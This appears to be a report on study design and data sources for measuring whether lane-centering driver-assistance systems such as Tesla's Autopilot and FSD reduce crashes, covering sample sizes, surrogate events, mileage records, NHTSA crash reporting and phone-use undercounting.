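A trial that counts only highway crashes would need more than 5.3 billion miles. Manually driven Teslas had 0.213 major collisions per million highway miles in 2025. At that rate, each group would have to drive about 20 billion highway miles to have 4,232 crashes. A car adds 4,600 highway miles a year if it covers 10,000 miles and 46% of them are on highways. Tesla recalled about two million American cars with Autopilot in 2023. If the trial split those cars into two equal groups, it would take more than four years.

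Counting every police-reported crash, instead of only those in which an airbag deploys, would shorten the trial to about nine months. This assumes that airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported highway crashes, which is NHTSA's estimate for all roads, and that lane centering prevents the same proportion of milder crashes as of airbag crashes.

Comparing driving with the system on and driving with it off avoids the dilution. On highways, this comparison would need about 1.7 billion miles with the system on and another 1.7 billion with it off to detect a 20% difference. Teslas drove roughly 1.2 billion highway miles with FSD in the first ten months of 2025. A case-crossover study would need about 640 crashes in which the setting differed from the one used on the earlier trip. If only a quarter of crashes qualify, as in the hypothetical example in the previous section, the study would have to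 start with about 2,600 crashes.

### Substitutes for crashes

Near-crashes, hard braking and lane departures happen far more often than crashes. If one of these events is 100 times as common as an airbag crash, a study can collect 355 of them in 4.4 million miles. Researchers call such events surrogate measures, and whether they work depends on how often they end in a crash:

crash rate ratio = event rate ratio × ratio of crashes per event

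A surrogate is accurate only if the last term is close to 1, meaning that an event is about as likely to end in a crash with the system on as with it off. Suppose lane centering halves the number of lane departures, but the remaining ones are twice as likely to end in a crash because the driver is looking at a phone. The crash rate would not change, but a study of lane departures would show a 50% improvement.

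Hard braking has a different flaw as a measure, because it depends on the driver noticing the hazard. A driver who sees a stopped car late and brakes hard is counted, but the drivers who hit the object on the Swedish test track would not have been, because none of them braked. A drop in hard braking could therefore mean that people are driving more safely or that they are paying less attention.

Near-crashes have the same problem if researchers identify them by a sudden evasive manoeuvre. It would be better to use the car's sensors to record every time it came within, say, 1.5 seconds of a collision, whether or not the driver reacted.

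The evidence that surrogates predict crashes is also weaker than it may seem. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) repeats a common estimate that looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of "a crash or near-crash event". Because that figure combines crashes and near-crashes, it cannot show that near-crashes predict crashes. Some insurers charge drivers more if they often brake hard, presumably because such drivers make more claims. But this difference between drivers doesn't show that a system that reduces hard braking also reduces crashes.

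In Tesla's figures, turning FSD on reduced automatic emergency braking activations by a larger percentage than major collisions, so there were more major collisions per activation than in manual driving. A study that used activations as a substitute for major collisions would therefore have exaggerated FSD's advantage. The difference may arise because FSD brakes early for the easier hazards and leaves only the hardest ones for emergency braking.

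Once a carmaker had enough crash data, it could measure crashes per surrogate event in each mode, then use those events to assess its next software version within weeks. It would have to check the ratio again after any major software change.

### What the records should contain

| Record | Why a study needs it |
|---|---|
| Whether lane centering, adaptive cruise control, lane keeping assistance and emergency braking were on, second by second | To separate the effect of steering from that of speed control, and to confirm that lane keeping assistance was available |
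| The time of each takeover, and whether the driver or the car ended the steering | To test different rules for crashes just after the system turns off |
| Road, weather, light and traffic | To compare driving of similar difficulty |
| Who was driving | To compare the same person with and without the system, since several people may share a car |
| Miles in each combination of systems, on each type of road | To calculate crash rates |
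| Every crash above one fixed level of severity | To avoid missing more crashes in one mode than in another |
| Software version | To avoid combining systems that behave differently |

The threshold for counting a crash matters as much as the mileage. Teoh and colleagues call their method of classifying driverless-car crashes from written descriptions unsustainable as the number of incidents grows. A threshold based on a sensor reading, such as a sudden change in speed of 8 km/h or more, would not require judgement. Researchers could compare the sensor records with police reports and insurance claims to find crashes for which the car sent no data.

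### Monthly or yearly mileage

Carmakers could estimate how far their cars travel from occasional odometer readings, without sending data on every trip. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) used odometer readings for 8.6 million small SUVs and pickups from nine carmakers, some from dealer visits and some sent wirelessly by the cars. The researchers tested their mileage estimates by hiding a known reading and calculating it from the others. The error was generally less than 500 miles when they had readings from before and after the hidden one, even if those were two years apart. Projecting forward from earlier readings alone was much less accurate and tended to overestimate the mileage.

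PARTS concludes that monthly or annual totals are enough for some safety analyses. It also recommends cumulative totals, because the next reading makes up for a lost message.

The study also supports the method behind much of the evidence on lane systems, which uses the number of times cars are hit from behind as a substitute for mileage. Using actual mileage, cars with lane keeping assistance, with or without lane centering, had 13% fewer road departures than cars without it. Using the substitute, with the same adjustments, the reduction was 15%. For automatic emergency braking, the reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead was 50% using mileage and 48% using the substitute.

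The method may be slightly biased, because cars with emergency braking were hit from behind about 6% less often per mile. The bias should matter little when comparing lane centering with lane keeping assistance, since nearly all cars in both groups have emergency braking.

The results also show why the sample-size formula gives only a minimum. The mileage analysis included 3,125 road departures, yet the 95% interval for the 13% reduction ran from a 25% increase to a 40% reduction. Based on the crash counts alone, the interval would have been roughly a 6% to 20% reduction. The published interval is about 4.5 times as wide on a logarithmic scale, probably in part because cars with and without lane systems differed in model year, which made the effects of the systems and model year hard to separate. Narrowing the interval to the same width through sample size alone would take about 20 times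 as many crashes. A randomised trial would largely avoid this problem because its groups would have the same mix of model years.

Calculating the crash rate with lane centering on requires the miles driven with it on, not just total mileage, because drivers use it only part of the time. Suppose a fleet covers 100 million miles in a year and has ten crashes with lane centering on. If the system was on for 50 million of those miles, the crash rate with it on was 0.2 per million miles. If it was on for only 5 million, the rate was 2 per million. PARTS had no data on which systems were on, who was driving, or the road and weather conditions. It identifies data on mileage with the systems available and engaged as a key improvement for future work.

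Separate mileage totals would solve much of this problem. A car could keep one for each of four states: lane centering with cruise control, cruise control with lane keeping assistance, manual driving with lane keeping assistance, and everything else. Splitting each total by three road types, day or night, and wet or dry would produce 48 numbers a month. Researchers would then need detailed logs only for the minute or so before each crash and, for a case-crossover study, for the same driver's earlier trip past that spot.

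### What existing sources lack

| Source | Which system was on | Miles in each state | Crashes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's Standing General Order | Partial automation on within 30 seconds of the crash | No | Serious crashes that the carmaker learns of |
| Event data recorders | In some cars, for the last few seconds | No | Crashes whose recorders investigators have read |
| PARTS | No, only what the factory fitted | No, only total miles for some models | Police-reported crashes in 16 states |
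| Insurance claims and driving apps | No | No, only total miles from apps | Claims, or crashes that a phone detects |
| Tesla's own logs | Yes | Yes, by type of road | Crashes for which the car sends an alert |

Tesla's logs come closest, but outsiders cannot examine them.

#### The Standing General Order

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, requires carmakers to report a crash if partial automation (Level 2) was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and someone was killed or taken to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck. Carmakers must also report a driverless car's crash if any vehicle needs towing, but towing alone doesn't make a Level 2 crash reportable. The reports can therefore leave out a Level 2 car that drifts into a guardrail and has to be towed, if no airbag deploys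 and nobody goes to hospital.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that the agency will receive about 3,704 Level 2 crash reports a year. That would be more than enough crashes for many of the comparisons above, but carmakers don't have to report how many cars they have sold or how far those cars travel. The order also collects no reports of crashes with lane keeping assistance alone, so even if carmakers reported the miles driven with partial automation on, researchers could use the data to calculate a crash rate only for partial automation.

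In May 2026, NHTSA rejected requests to add mileage and near-misses to its crash-reporting order. It argued that the order is meant to give early warning of possible defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that collecting more data would burden carmakers. The agency can still ask a carmaker for mileage during an investigation, as it did after the Autopilot recall.

NHTSA warns on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* web page that the crash reports published there are not statistically representative, because carmakers differ in how they learn of crashes.

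NHTSA plans to replace the order with a permanent regulation. The law firm Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* quotes the agency as considering whether to require fleet sizes and miles travelled. To help answer this question, the rule would have to separate miles by system state and include crashes that happened with lane centering off.

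Bills in Congress would require more mileage reporting, but mainly for driverless cars. Senator Markey's office (2026) announced the AV Safety Data Act in January. According to Congress.wiki, the bill would require monthly mileage by model, software version, road type and location, but would include Level 2 data only under strict conditions. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, the SELF DRIVE Act would require quarterly totals of miles driven with the automation engaged, but only for automated driving systems, which excludes lane centering under a supervising driver.

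#### Recorders and European reports

Event data recorders save a short record of the car's speed, braking and other readings when it crashes. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2025) proposes revising a rule the agency issued in December 2024. The 2024 rule lengthened the required pre-crash recording from five seconds to 20. The longer recording would identify many crashes that happen just after the driver takes over, provided the recorder also stores whether lane centering was on. But recorders don't record the miles driven without a crash, and researchers usually need access to the car to read them.

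UN Regulation 171, which applies in Europe, requires carmakers to monitor how their systems operate and report to the authority that approved them. These reports could help a regulator spot problems, but they do not give outside researchers matched crash and mileage data for lane keeping assistance alone.

### Phone use missing from police reports

Police reports can show that a car left its lane, but rarely that the driver was using a phone. Cox, Teoh and MacInnis (2026), in *Undercounting of cellphone use in police crash reports*, linked nearly 17,000 police-reported crashes in four states to data from safe-driving apps, which many insurers offer. They treated two records within 15 minutes and one mile of each other as the same crash.

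The apps recorded phone use in the 30 seconds before 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes. The police recorded it in less than 1%. Cox and colleagues conclude that police reports may undercount phone use by a factor of at least seven. In the two-vehicle crashes, the apps detected 590 cases of tapping, swiping or other handling of a phone, while the police recorded 17. The app data and police reports matched on the type of use in only three of the nearly 17,000 crashes.

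The monitoring apps count an unlocked phone showing a map as phone use, even if the driver never looks at it. They also miss apps that drivers operate through the car's screen with CarPlay or Android Auto. The drivers had volunteered for monitoring, so other drivers may use their phones more.

A study based on police reports could miss even a large increase in phone-related crashes with lane centering. Suppose drivers used a phone before 7% of crashes in manual driving and 14% with lane centering on, and police noticed one case in seven. Phone use would then appear in 1% of reports for manual driving and 2% for lane centering. With 500 crashes in each group, that is 5 cases against 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

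App data would help explain why crash rates differ, but researchers should not simply adjust for phone use at the time of the crash, because lane centering may affect phone use. A driver's phone use before getting the system is a better measure of whether different kinds of people chose it.

Insurers already have much of this information. IIHS's *Safe driving apps open up a new information source for research* points out that the apps can show what a driver was doing throughout a trip, not only before a crash. Insurers also know about crashes that nobody reported to the police. They lack data on the state of the steering system, which only the car records. Linking insurers' data to the car's records would show whether the same driver uses a phone more with lane centering on, and whether that driver also crashes more.

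### Who could hold the data

Carmakers have some legitimate reasons to keep logs confidential, since competitors could learn from a detailed record where a system fails. But a crash count and a mileage total reveal very little about how the software works. NHTSA's current order already limits confidentiality claims to three items: the name of the system version, whether the car was operating where the system was designed to work, and the written account of the crash. These are some of the most useful details for judging whether the steering contributed to the crash.

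Privacy is a stronger objection to sharing complete logs, because a second-by-second record of a car's location shows where its driver lives and works. To protect people's identities, NHTSA withholds the last six characters of each vehicle identification number and the day of the crash. This also makes it hard for researchers to match a report to police or insurance records.

An independent organisation could do the matching and release only the totals. MITRE already does something similar for PARTS by replacing identification numbers with codes that stay the same across mileage, equipment and crash records. Carmakers could keep the complete trip logs and send the organisation the 48 monthly totals and a short log for each crash. Outside researchers could submit their analyses to MITRE without seeing any individual driver's data.

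PARTS would need to change before it could settle a disputed question about its members' products, because participation is voluntary and MITRE conducted the main PARTS study at the partners' direction. A law or regulation could require carmakers to contribute data, and the organisation holding the data could publish its analysis plan in advance and release the results whatever they are.

Tesla is not among the 11 carmakers that MITRE lists as PARTS participants, so PARTS could not currently use Tesla's logs to study the withdrawal of Autosteer. General Motors is a member, and researchers have already used data sent wirelessly by thousands of its cars to measure how much people drive with Super Cruise. Those records would be a practical place to start if they also included crashes and the miles driven with adaptive cruise control alone.
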